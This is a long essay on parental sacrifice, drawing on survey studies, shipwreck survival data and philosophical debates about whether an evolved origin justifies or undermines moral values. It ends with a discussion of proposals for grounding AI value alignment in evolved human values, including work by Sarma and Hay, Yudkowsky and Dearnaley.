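Economists have studied parental sacrifice by asking how much parents would pay to protect a child's health and their own. In 2004 Mark Dickie and Victoria Messman reported that American parents valued relief from a short illness about twice as highly for their child as for themselves, though the difference was smaller for older children. In 2010 James Hammitt and Kevin Haninger found that Americans would also pay nearly twice as much to reduce a child's risk of a fatal disease as to reduce their own. In an earlier survey by Jin-Tan Liu and colleagues, mothers in Taiwan offered more to prevent a child's cold than their own.

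Paying twice as much for a child's health as for one's own can be consistent with Hamilton's rule, even though the rule counts a child's reproduction at half the value of the parent's own. The result depends on how many children each can still expect. If the child will have two, they count as one for the parent, which is twice the half a child that an older parent might still have on average. By the same reasoning, a younger parent who expects two more children should value her own health twice as highly as her child's, but few parents would say that they do. Comparing younger and older parents with similar incomes would test this directly.

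The effect of the child's age is also hard to reconcile with the evolutionary account. A child's reproductive value rises until adolescence, so parents might be expected to offer more as the child grows. They may offer less because older children cope better with illness, and selection could have favoured that response too. Norms explain the results at least as well. Parents know that they are supposed to put their children first, and they can easily offer large amounts in a survey when they don't have to pay.

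### Women and children first

The stakes were much higher on the Titanic, which sank in 1912 after hitting an iceberg. Men stood back while women and children boarded the lifeboats. *Interaction of natural survival instincts and internalized social norms* (Frey, Savage and Torgler, 2010) compared the Titanic with the Lusitania, a similar British liner that a German submarine torpedoed in 1915. The Titanic sank in 160 minutes and the Lusitania in about 18.

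The Press Herald reported that being a child raised a Titanic passenger's chance of survival by 14.8 percentage points, accompanying a child raised it by 19.6 points, and being a woman raised it by more than 50. On the Lusitania, fit young adults were the most likely to survive. Frey and colleagues concluded that time pressure was crucial, because people's first impulse is to save themselves and social norms restrain them only if there is time.

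This is difficult to establish from two ships. Smithsonian Magazine's *Titanic vs. Lusitania* notes that both captains gave women and children priority, but that the Lusitania tilted so far to one side that the crew could not launch all its lifeboats. Many passengers then needed strength to survive, whether or not the people around them wanted to help.

According to HeraldNet's *Women and children first?*, Benno Torgler also offered an evolutionary explanation of the men's behaviour on the Titanic, suggesting that people highly value women of reproductive age because the species depends on its offspring to survive. But selection does not generally favour individuals who die for the good of their species, and under Hamilton's rule a man gets no genetic benefit from drowning to save an unrelated woman.

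Elinder and Erixson (2012), in *Gender, social norms, and survival in maritime disasters*, examined 18 shipwrecks between 1852 and 2011, involving more than 15,000 people. How fast a ship sank made no clear difference to how women fared compared with men. The counts in their working paper, *Every man for himself* (2012), show that the Titanic was an exception. The table leaves out the Lusitania.

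| Survivors | Titanic | 16 other shipwrecks |
|---|---|---|
| Male passengers | 17% (132 of 782) | 37% (1,802 of 4,812) |
| Female passengers | 75% (300 of 402) | 27% (849 of 3,184) |
| Children | 51% (68 of 133) | 15% (95 of 621, on nine ships) |
| Crew | 24% (212 of 891) | 61% (1,441 of 2,359) |

Elinder and Erixson estimated that women were about half as likely to survive as men, after allowing for differences between the 16 ships and counting crew as well as passengers. Women had a clear advantage on just two of the 18 ships, the Titanic and the Birkenhead. When a captain ordered women and children to go first, women's chances improved by about 10 percentage points relative to men's. Even then, according to Uppsala University's *Titanic is an Exception among Disasters at Sea* (2012), women did better than men only if a threat of violence enforced the order. On the Titanic, officers reportedly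 shot at men who disobeyed. The captain of the American steamer Arctic gave the same order in 1854, but the crew took many of the lifeboat places, and every woman and child died.

Elinder and Erixson conclude that "every man for himself" best describes how people behave in shipwrecks. This fits the evolutionary account of self-regard, since few of the women were related to the men who could have given up a place. It also suggests that the well-known norm of "women and children first" was too weak to overcome fear unless someone enforced it. Women did worse on British ships than on others, by 10 to 15 percentage points, even though the men on British ships had a particular reputation for gallantry.

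Children's survival figures are a poor measure of what parents did, even though they seem to count against parental care. Small children cannot swim far or climb a steeply sloping staircase. When the cruise ship Bulgaria sank within minutes on the Volga in 2011, most of the children were in the music room, many without a parent. When the ferry Princess Victoria sank off Northern Ireland in 1953, all 31 women and all five children listed as aboard died, including some who had got into a lifeboat that the waves smashed against the ship.

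Elinder and Erixson also found that passengers travelling in a group were less likely to survive than those travelling alone. Families may have moved more slowly, or they may have refused to separate. Research on other emergencies supports the second explanation. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* describes existing relationships as a reason people stay with and help those they know, even at risk to themselves. *Avoid All the Competitive Ones*, a study of an evacuation drill, describes the popular picture of panic and selfishness in disasters as often a myth.

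To find out how much parents risked, researchers would need to know who was related to whom, where they were when the ship began to sink, and who turned back. Passenger lists rarely contain that information. If a father reached the deck, went back below for his daughter and drowned with her, the records would show only that a man and a child died.

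## Whether an evolved origin justifies or undermines a value

A father who goes back below deck for his daughter presumably thinks he ought to. Neither survival records nor surveys of what other people say they would do can show whether he is right. Some philosophers think the evolved origin of his belief supports it, while others think it gives him a reason to doubt it. On a more selective argument, evolution discredits his special concern for his own child but not a duty to care equally about everyone's children.

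### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume remarked that writers on morality begin with claims about what is the case, then start without warning to say what ought to be. He thought they owed their readers an explanation. The simplest evolutionary defence of parental care makes the same jump:

1. Natural selection produced parents who protect their children.
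2. Therefore parents ought to protect their children.

The argument that parents ought to care for their children because they evolved to do so needs another premise, such as that people ought to do whatever selection disposed them to do. Hardly anyone would accept that premise, since selection also produced male mice that kill pups. A better premise is that people ought to protect those who are helpless and depend on them. The argument then works, but it would work just as well if parents' love for their children were learned rather than evolved.

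Facts about human nature still matter to ethics, and Hume himself based morality on human sentiments. If nearly all parents love their own children most, a rule forbidding them to do so would cause misery. Anyone who thinks misery is bad has a reason to reject the rule, but "misery is bad" is already a claim about value.

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought there was at least one exception to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that anyone who looks at a newborn baby can see that somebody ought to take care of it. He accepted that people can ignore this obligation, but he denied that it depends on pity and held that it would exist even if people had no natural instinct to help.

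The first premise of his argument is that people who understand how helpless a newborn is will recognise the obligation. This is roughly true. Even a mother who leaves her baby at a foundling home may do so because she thinks somebody ought to feed it. The second premise, that they are perceiving a fact about the baby, is harder to defend. If selection has disposed people to care for babies, the obligation will seem obvious to them whether or not it exists.

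Need alone also does not create an obligation, since a tapeworm needs a host. Jonas must mean the need of a being whose life matters, which is the kind of premise Hume asked for. People may well be more certain that a baby's life matters than they could be of any argument for it. In that case they do not have to derive the obligation from anything, but Jonas still has not derived an "ought" from an "is".

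### Natural goodness

The English philosopher Philippa Foot looked for a standard in the way people evaluate living things. An oak with shallow roots is a defective oak, because oaks need deep roots to stay upright. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she argued that a lioness is defective if she does not teach her cubs to hunt, and that human parents are defective if they do not teach their children what they need to survive. Her case for parental care is roughly this:

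1. A living thing is defective if it lacks what members of its species need to live well in their characteristic way.
2. Human beings cannot live well unless adults look after children.
3. So a parent who neglects a child is defective as a human being.
4. A defect in what a person chooses to do is a moral defect.

The second premise is plainly true. The first is reasonable for roots and eyesight but less so for conduct. A male lion that takes over a pride often kills the cubs, so a male that spares them might count as defective. Foot could accept that, since it would imply nothing about people. But raiding neighbours has been characteristic of many human societies, and she has to explain why it is not part of the human standard. She could say that raiding prevents people from living well, but that depends on a view of the good human life that biology does not supply.

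Foot seems to have seen this. She thought that infertility was a defect but that choosing to have no children was not, because human good is more than survival and reproduction. She also said that she did not use "function" as evolutionary biologists do.

Walsh, in *Evolutionary Ethics without the Error*, rejects her theory because it makes virtue part of the virtuous person's own flourishing and ties the function of a trait to welfare. Neither idea fits well with natural selection, which favours traits that spread even if they do their owners no good. For example, the hormones that bring a salmon to spawn also help to kill it.

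The fourth premise has a different weakness. A man who neglects his son might agree that he is a poor specimen of humanity and ask why he should mind. The best answer is that his son is hungry, which is not a claim about the species.

### Lewis on conflicting instincts

C. S. Lewis, the British writer and literary scholar, argued that instinct could not be the basis of values, partly because people have several instincts and they conflict. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he imagined a reformer who discards traditional morality and proposes to follow an instinct to preserve the species. Lewis asked why anyone ought to follow it. He argued that nobody needs to urge people to follow an instinct they cannot resist, and that if they can resist it, they need a reason to follow it. A second instinct telling them to obey the first would need a reason too.

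A reformer might say that preserving the species comes before preserving oneself. Lewis thought this rule of priority could not come from either instinct, since a person who consults only one of them has already decided between them. Calling one instinct "deeper" does not justify the rule. If "deeper" means stronger or more widespread, that gives no one a reason to obey the instinct, and if it means more important, it is a value judgement that the reformer still has to defend.

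Lewis also doubted that people have any instinct to preserve the species. He thought they had an urge to protect their children and grandchildren, and that this urge weakens for more distant descendants. Hamilton's rule predicts a similar decline, because relatedness halves with each generation.

Biology does provide a ranking. In the earlier example of three mothers, selection favoured a rescue by the young mother if her risk of death was no more than 10 per cent. But Lewis's question applies to this ranking too, because knowing the figure does not give her a reason to refuse a risk of 11 per cent.

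Lewis answered that there is an objective moral order, which he called the Tao, and that civilisations around the world have recognised it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that Lewis never properly faces the possibility that no such order exists. Even if it exists, selection may have given people beliefs that do not match it.

### Bees with a conscience

Darwin suggested that our moral beliefs could have been very different. If people grew up in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty" to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees kill males and queens kill rival queens, and he thought both instincts evolved because they benefited the hive.

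Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a "superior bee" would look for a milder solution. Darwin doubted it, because many human societies had used female infanticide to limit their numbers. Darwin's answer is weak because Sidgwick was speculating about what a bee might conclude if it could reason well, and many people have reasoned their way to rejecting infanticide.

Darwin did not conclude that morality was an illusion, but his example suggests an argument for doubting it:

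1. If people had evolved like bees, they would believe in killing their brothers as firmly as they now believe in protecting their children.
2. A belief loses support if a different history would have produced the opposite belief, held just as firmly.
3. So the belief in protecting children loses support.

One problem with the first premise is that the two beliefs may not be opposites. If a hive with too many males would starve, a bee and a human parent could both be following the principle of keeping the community alive.

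The second premise is too strong. A woman born in ancient Rome would probably have believed that the sun goes round the earth, but this gives a modern astronomer no reason to doubt that the earth goes round the sun. The astronomer's evidence depends on how the planets move. The argument succeeds only if moral beliefs have no similar connection with moral truth.

### Street's dilemma

The American philosopher Sharon Street argued in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that evolved values lack a justification if realists are right about moral truth. She defines realism as the view that some things are good or right independently of anything people value, or would value after reflection.

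Street's first premise is that selection has had an enormous influence on human values. Almost everywhere, people judge that they have reason to do what helps them survive, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Creatures that judged the reverse would have left few descendants. In her account, selection influenced these judgements indirectly. It shaped simpler tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's sense that a threat to its young calls for a response, and these tendencies then influenced what people came to judge. She admits that the biology is partly speculative, and that other forces, such as culture and reflection, have shaped values too.

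Realists then have to explain how these evolutionary influences are related to moral truth. Street compares realists who say there is no relation to someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and who could arrive only by luck. She lists six common judgements about reasons, including the two about survival and children. If each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be one in 64, and people have many more than six basic values.

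A realist might reply that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street answers that reflection always tests some values against others. If selection distorted all the values a person started with, that person has no sound values to test the others against.

The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the tracking account, and she thinks it is a poor scientific hypothesis. A parent who judges that she ought to protect her child will tend to protect it, and so leave more descendants, whether or not the judgement is true. The truth of the judgement therefore does not help explain why selection favoured it. By contrast, a parent who wrongly believes there is no leopard in the tree may lose her child, so selection has favoured fairly accurate beliefs about leopards.

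Street concludes that realists must either accept that most moral beliefs are probably false or rely on bad science. Any good scientific explanation that covered most of people's values without mentioning moral truths would raise the same problem, whether or not it was Darwinian. A realist therefore gains little by explaining values by upbringing instead of natural selection.

### How realists reply

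Some realists defend the tracking account directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. More often, realists accept that selection did not respond to moral truth but deny that this makes true moral beliefs a matter of luck. Suppose a child's survival really is good. Selection favours parents who value it, because they leave more descendants, so parents were always likely to believe, correctly, that it is good. Philosophers call this a third-factor account, because a third thing, here the child's survival, connects the belief with the truth.

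Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, turns the idea into an argument from two cases. In the version about pain, either pain is bad or it is not. If pain is bad, selection has led people to a true belief about it. If pain is not bad, people are seriously mistaken, but they would have been mistaken no matter what caused their belief, so evolution makes the realist's position no worse.

The third-factor reply also shows what is wrong with the one-in-64 calculation. Someone who is confident that a child's survival is good will not accept that the belief had only an even chance of being true. But the reply assumes the belief that is in doubt. Its defenders point out that people also cannot show that their eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they see. The comparison is fair, but one of Darwin's bees could argue in the same way that killing her brothers is good, that selection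 favoured bees who thought so, and that those bees were therefore right. Realists who use a third-factor account may stay confident in their own values without being able to give the bee a reason to doubt hers.

### Values without independent truths

Street's solution is to give up realism. On the constructivist view she uses as an example, whether someone has a reason to act depends on that person's values. A mother has a reason to protect her child if she would still judge that she has one after adjusting her values until they fitted together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Selection helps to explain the values she started with, so it is no coincidence that she often has reason to do the kinds of things that helped her ancestors to reproduce.

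Constructivists can still say that people make mistakes. A man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgement would not survive a comparison with the rest of his values. The difficult case is a father who cares nothing for his daughter and whose values are all consistent with this indifference. Constructivism implies that her hunger gives him no reason to feed her. Other people may have good reason to make him feed her, but they cannot truthfully say that he has overlooked a reason of his own. In later work, Street accepted similar conclusions about imaginary people with consistent but repellent values.

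Most people would find that hard to accept, but their reluctance doesn't refute it, because selection would have encouraged the conviction that the father must be making a mistake.

### Sidgwick's two principles

Realists could also concede that Street is right about most moral beliefs and look for one that selection cannot explain. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer found their candidate in Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), which defends a principle of universal benevolence. Davies (2015) sets out Sidgwick's argument for it:

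1. From the point of view of the universe, no individual's good is more important than any other's.
2. A rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at one part of it.
3. So each person ought to give other people's good as much weight as her own, unless it is smaller, or harder to know or to achieve.

Davies objects that the first premise would be true even if nobody's good had any importance from that point of view, just as two empty bank accounts hold equal amounts. In that case, the second premise would give people no reason to help anyone. Sidgwick needs the further claim that each person's good matters objectively. Many people would grant that claim, but it is harder to call self-evident.

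Sidgwick also worried that it is just as rational for a person to aim at her own greatest good (rational egoism) as at the greatest good of everyone (universal benevolence). The two principles often support the same choice, but not always. Parfit imagined a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who has longer to live. If you can expect 30 more years and she can expect 31, you should save her according to universal benevolence and yourself according to egoism. Sidgwick could find no rational way to choose between the principles, and he called this the dualism of practical reason.

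Parfit thought Sidgwick had overlooked a third possibility, that self-interest and impartial benevolence both provide reasons and neither is always decisive. One extra year of life for a stranger would then be too weak a reason to require you to drown, while saving a thousand strangers might be strong enough. This is close to what most people believe, but it leaves open how to weigh the two kinds of reason.

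### The selective argument

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to decide between Sidgwick's principles. In their later book on Sidgwick, they say that a moral intuition is most reliable if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree with it, and it can't plausibly be explained as the result of evolution or some other process unconnected with truth. They think universal benevolence meets all three conditions, while egoism and partiality towards one's family fail the last.

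De Lazari-Radek and Singer use an analogy with advanced mathematics to explain how people could discover a principle that is bad for their own reproduction. Being able to prove Fermat's last theorem didn't help anyone's ancestors have more children, but selection favoured a general ability to reason, which also allows people to do mathematics. An ability that worked only when it was useful would have been less likely to evolve. In the same way, they suggest, people can use reason to recognise that a stranger's good matters as much as their own.

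Critics have attacked every step. One objection is that selection explains egoism no better than benevolence. In *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, Hooker (2016) imagines a man who is too old to have more children and can help either his very elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. Suppose he can give his mother ten more years of life, his daughter one or himself two. According to egoism, he should help himself. Selection favours helping his daughter, since she is the only one of the three likely to have more children. According to common-sense morality, he should help his mother, because she would benefit most. If so, selection explains neither egoism nor what most people would think he ought to do.

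Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, grant that egoism is not exactly what selection favours, but reply that looking after oneself usually helps a person to reproduce, while making sacrifices for strangers usually does not. Universal benevolence also requires Jack to help his mother, so the example is consistent with their view. They would be more suspicious if he chose his mother over a stranger who could gain fifteen years. They note that people learn morality mostly from their parents and other elders, so they would not be surprised if it favoured parents' interests.

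This is a good reply to Hooker, but it replaces evolution with upbringing, and upbringing might explain universal benevolence too. Hooker suggests that such benevolence could have spread through belief in a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. It could also have developed from sympathy that people first felt for their offspring and then learned to extend.

Another objection is that a belief's lack of an evolutionary explanation is not evidence that it is true. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, argues that if belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of reasoning, that already explains why people hold it. The comparison with mathematics shows how people could have developed an ability to recognise moral truths, but not that they did. Hauskeller adds that a woman who wants to survive can rationally look after herself first, even if egoism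 is not an objective truth.

The premise that an evolved origin discredits a belief also needs to be restricted. Selection probably gave people their ability to do simple arithmetic, but nobody takes that as a reason to doubt that 7 + 5 = 12. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that getting arithmetic wrong would have been dangerous. If a mother sees three wolves go behind a rock and two come out, she had better conclude that one is still there. Mistakes about moral truth need not have harmed anyone's chances of reproducing. Street draws the same contrast, and it seems right to judge a belief's origin by whether mistakes would have mattered for survival or reproduction.

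Singer and de Lazari-Radek themselves call their argument persuasive but not decisive. Andes (2019) concludes in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that evolution discredits both of Sidgwick's principles or neither. Crisp (2016) likewise holds in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure* that the two are equally vulnerable.

In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) doubts egoism more than he did before. He imagines one planet whose rational inhabitants waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. Those on the first planet seem to him less rational. He also suspects there may be no lasting self for egoism to serve. These reasons for doubting egoism are mostly philosophical, and someone could accept them without having heard of natural selection.

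### Whether pain is bad

The most damaging objection comes from *Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014), which points out that universal benevolence requires people to treat everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good is. To get any guidance from it, people need further beliefs, such as that suffering is bad. Yet that belief is among the easiest to explain by selection, because an animal that enjoyed injury would have left few descendants.

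If an evolved origin is enough to discredit a mother's belief that she should put her own child first, it also discredits the belief that her child's pain is bad. Some ideas about a good life might survive, such as celibate devotion to God or solitary philosophical contemplation. But a utilitarian who relied only on those ideas would have no objection to torture as such, and that is not the utilitarianism Singer defends.

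De Lazari-Radek and Singer had already replied that if every theory of well-being has an evolutionary explanation, none is at a disadvantage compared with the others. Kahane compares this reply to members of a cult who disagree about why their leader is great. If they discover that they all believe in his greatness only because someone brainwashed them, they should not simply go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

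They might instead say that the badness of pain survives rational reflection, or use a third-factor account to defend it. Kahane answers that a mother can defend partiality in the same ways. Many people have reflected carefully and still think they owe more to their own children. She could also avoid the problem by giving up realism, as Street does. But if moral truth depends on what people value, it will be hard to show that everyone ought to be impartial, since few people value strangers as much as their own children.

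The most promising response is that pain is a special case, because anyone who burns a hand can feel directly that the pain is bad. Kahane replies that even if people feel a pain and know what it is like, evolution could still explain their belief that it is bad. This is true, but experience of a burn still seems to be better evidence about pain than a strong feeling of obligation is about family duties. Whether this evidence is good enough depends on whether people can perceive a pain's badness as well as the sensation, which philosophers dispute.

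### Partiality without biology

Other philosophers defend partiality without discussing its origin. In his essay *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams described a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Some moral theorists would want him to reason that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife. Williams thought this gave him "one thought too many", since his wife might have hoped that the first thought would be enough. His underlying argument was that deep attachments give people a reason to go on living, and so to care about morality at all, and that people cannot have such attachments if they always check them against an impartial principle first.

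Utilitarians can agree that the husband in Williams's case should not stop to calculate. They can say that people's lives go better when people love one another in this way, and that philosophers can justify his choice afterwards. The case is therefore stronger as an account of love than as a proof that partiality is right. Partiality also needs limits, since a judge who acquits her son simply because he is her son ignores her duty to be impartial.

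In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler argued that morality should permit people to give extra weight to their own interests. Suppose a woman may count each year of her own life as ten years of someone else's. She can give a stranger 30 more years by taking a risk that would shorten her own life expectancy by five. She may refuse, because her five years count as 50. If the risk would shorten her life expectancy by only one year, that counts as ten, and she has to help. She is always free to make the sacrifice.

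A weight of ten corresponds to a welfare trade-off ratio of 0.1 for the stranger, but the ratio describes how people choose, whereas Scheffler's weight limits what they may choose. He defended the permission by saying that people have their own point of view and naturally care about their projects and attachments out of proportion to their importance in the world as a whole. Selection probably helps to explain this fact about human psychology, but Scheffler's argument is that morality should take account of what people are like, however they came to be that way.

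Scheffler did not say exactly what the weight should be. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that if a woman may refuse to spend a large sum to save a stranger, the same weighting seems to allow her to kill a stranger to gain that sum. Scheffler's permission therefore needs a separate rule against doing harm. The permission also does not explain parental duties, because a father who is merely permitted to favour his daughter may decide not to.

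Niko Kolodny comes closer to explaining them. In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), he argued that a parent's reason for loving a child is the relationship between them. If the reason were the child's good qualities, the parent would have the same reason to love any other child with those qualities, and a better reason to love a cleverer or kinder one. In a 2010 article, he asked which relationships justify partiality, taking parents and children as his main case.

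The relationships that justify partiality need not be the ones selection favours. A nurse who has brought up an abandoned boy for ten years has a relatedness to him of about zero, while a man who fathered him and never met him has a relatedness of one half. If shared history is what matters, the nurse has the stronger reason to put the boy first. If biological parenthood matters too, its defenders need a reason other than that favouring biological children spread our ancestors' genes. Kolodny's approach also has to exclude some relationships. Members of a gang may have a long history together, but that does not seem to justify protecting one another from the police.

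A critic can still say that people find these arguments convincing because they evolved to love their families. De Lazari-Radek and Singer allow that a greater duty to one's own children might be justified, but not merely because people feel strongly that it is. Crisp agrees, and adds that the same standard applies to universal benevolence.

### What each side has to give up

Suppose a mother can save either her son or two children she has never met from a fire. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's principle favours the two children, other things being equal. To use evolution against the mother's belief that she should save her son, they must either give up their confidence that burning to death would be bad for any of the three, or support that confidence in a way that she cannot also use to support her belief. They could instead defend impartiality without the evolutionary argument, but then they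 would have to answer her reasons one by one.

A realist who sides with the mother has to trust a conviction that nobody can check from a neutral position. That realist then can't dismiss a utilitarian's convictions, or a superior bee's, simply by explaining where they came from. A constructivist can say that the mother is right to save her son if her choice fits with everything else she values. But on this view, another mother with different but equally consistent values might have no reason to save any of the people in danger.

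Those who defend partiality through relationships need to stop treating the strength of a mother's love as proof that she is right to favor her child. They also need to explain the limits of partiality, because most people who think she may save her son before two children she doesn't know would hesitate if there were two hundred. Hamilton's rule sets no such limit, but very few people would accept that as a reason to let two hundred children die.

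## Evolved human values as a standard for a designed agent

People may disagree about whether a mother should save her son from a fire before two children she has never met, but few would expect her to stop loving him. A firefighting robot has no child of its own, and its makers have to decide in advance whom it should save. They might use evolved human values to decide what the robot protects. Whether it should also love children or fear the fire is a separate question. A midwife, for example, can help a mother bond with her baby without becoming attached to the baby. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's proposal to give AI systems something like a maternal instinct concerns the machine's own motives, while the proposals below are mainly about what it should protect.

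Value alignment is the task of making a machine's goals compatible with human values. Intelligence alone will not achieve it, because a very capable machine could in principle have almost any goal. For example, a household robot might cook the family's cat because it knows that the cat is nutritious but not that the family loves it. Greater intelligence might only make the robot better at cooking the cat if it did not also learn about the family's feelings.

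### Mammalian values as a starting point

Any list of human values that programmers write in advance will probably leave something out, so many researchers want machines to learn values by observing what people do. Such a machine still needs initial assumptions. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, suggest taking them from biology. They divide human values into three parts: the motives that humans share with other mammals, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural history. For the mammalian part, they use Jaak Panksepp and Lucy Biven's seven emotional systems: seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic or grief, and play.

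Suppose a household machine sees a mother give her daughter the last of the food, and that a mother who cares about her daughter's welfare is four times as likely to do this as one who is simply not hungry. If the machine starts with a 1 per cent estimate that she cares, it will need seven such observations to become 99 per cent sure. If it starts at 90 per cent, because mammalian mothers usually care for their young, it will need only two. Sarma and Hay point out that a machine that learns from fewer examples is less likely to do harm while learning. However, starting at 90 per cent would also make it slower to recognise a mother who neglects her child.

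Sarma and Hay's biology is partly doubtful, because they link care to oxytocin and the ventromedial hypothalamus but leave out the preoptic area. This hardly weakens the proposal, which relies only on the fact that mothers usually care, not on which cells are responsible. The absence of self-worth from the list matters more. A machine would have to learn about it from human thought and culture, and people's behaviour can be misleading. From observing Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who always puts her husband's wishes first, it might infer that her own interests hardly matter to her.

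De Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes a partial remedy in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He argues that people care about much more than their actions can show, but that their values have a rational structure, so a machine could infer some of them from others. For example, if the deferential wife wants her daughter to have friends and interests of her own, that is some evidence that she would value them for herself too.

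Sarma and Hay also imagine a machine that has mammalian values of its own and refines them by studying human literature and film. Their argument about learning does not require the machine to have such values, because it can assume that parents love their children without loving anyone itself.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, had earlier made a proposal that starts from people's wishes, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but has not really helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

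Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent machine should begin by working out the volition of humankind. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, had longer to think, and were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and tells himself that he is protecting the public, but his real motive is hatred, and he would be horrified by the plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition. Finally, the machine would predict what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", because people often become better by living and arguing with others.

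The volition is "coherent" where people's predicted wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes also count, so a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky thought the machine should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and should leave options open where wishes diverge. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, he thought it should fail visibly and safely instead of guessing.

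Yudkowsky wrote that the essay became obsolete within two days because he had confused a procedure for asking people what they want with a description of a good world to live in. He still meant the procedure to be a first step that people could replace with something better.

### Values as shared adaptations

Roger Dearnaley, an independent AI alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky's definition is too loose, because nobody can yet tell whether the process would settle on a single answer. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), he suggests telling machines to look for human values in evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour and mental traits by natural selection. His argument is roughly this:

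1. Human values are the preferences about outcomes that people share because of how they evolved.
2. These preferences rank some outcomes but not all of them.
3. An AI system is a tool, and people make tools for their own benefit.
4. So an AI system should serve people's shared preferences, and should value its own survival only as a means of doing so.
5. Those preferences include fairness, so it should count everyone equally.

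The preferences in the first step range from honesty to flowers and mild weather. They include what people want for themselves and their relatives, and the compromises that allow them to live together. For example, a woman might want all the money in the local bank but accept that most of it belongs to other people.

The second step describes a partial ordering. Suppose a decision could make a mother and her son both happy, only the mother happy, only the son happy, or neither happy. Shared values rank the first outcome highest and the last lowest, but may not rank the middle two against each other. Leaving ties aside, two complete rankings then fit human values, one favouring the mother and one favouring the son. Dearnaley accepts this and expects different societies to make different choices within the limits of those shared values.

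For the third step, he borrows Richard Dawkins's concept of the extended phenotype, the effects an animal's genes have outside its body. A beaver's dam has no offspring, so selection shapes dam-building to benefit beavers, not dams. Any intelligent creature that evolved would have a drive to look after itself, but people can try to build a machine without one. In *2.5. Evolution and Ethics* (2024), Dearnaley had called the proper aim of such a machine "creator-interest", in contrast to self-interest.

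One objection is that a fact about beavers and tools cannot show what anyone ought to build. Dearnaley replies that he uses "ought" as an engineer does when she says that a bridge ought to have stronger beams. This avoids Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" if everyone agrees on what the bridge is for. But people do not agree on what AI is for, so the engineer's "ought" does not settle the main dispute.

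Dearnaley's descriptions of the goal also differ. In the 2024 essay, the machine's purpose is to maximise its creators' evolutionary fitness, while in the 2025 essay it is to serve the preferences that evolution gave them. The later version is much better, because a machine that maximised fitness might try to stop couples from using contraception. A reply in the discussion of his *Constitutional AI Alignment* (2026) defends the language of fitness as precise. If people became sterile and something replaced them, they would all have zero fitness. That catastrophe is a failure by this measure, but a couple who are happy without children may have failed by it too.

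### Replies to the objections

Evolution also gave people less attractive motives. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay objected that human values include ambition and the wish to dominate, and that deriving values from evolutionary psychology is likely to lead to tribalism. A machine can protect ambitious people without being ambitious itself, which partly answers the objection. But some people want to rule over others, and a machine that serves human preferences has to decide whether to help them do so.

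On tribalism, Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. This is good advice for avoiding extinction, but it gives less support to counting everyone equally. A powerful nation might exploit a weak one for centuries without risking its own survival. Dearnaley has to rely on fairness to explain why a machine should not help it do so, and people's evolved sense of fairness has often excluded foreigners. Equal treatment therefore needs an argument like Hill's, that people have equal moral standing simply because they are people.

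The same commenter said that people's values visibly conflict every day. Sarma and Hay suggest that many apparent conflicts are between positions, not values. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian food because he likes noodles, a Thai restaurant may suit both. Sarma and Hay think a more intelligent machine might find similar solutions to disputes that seem hopeless to people. It probably would find some, but when two patients need the same kidney, both may want exactly the same thing, and understanding them better will not let both have it.

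Dearnaley answers that his definition covers only the values that the great majority of people share. He adds that some differences may themselves follow a shared pattern. For instance, if people who grow up in danger consistently care more about social unity, that tendency could be an adaptation. A definition can leave out the values people don't share, but a machine that allocates kidneys has to choose a patient even when people disagree about who should get the kidney, and its makers cannot claim that shared human values determined the choice.

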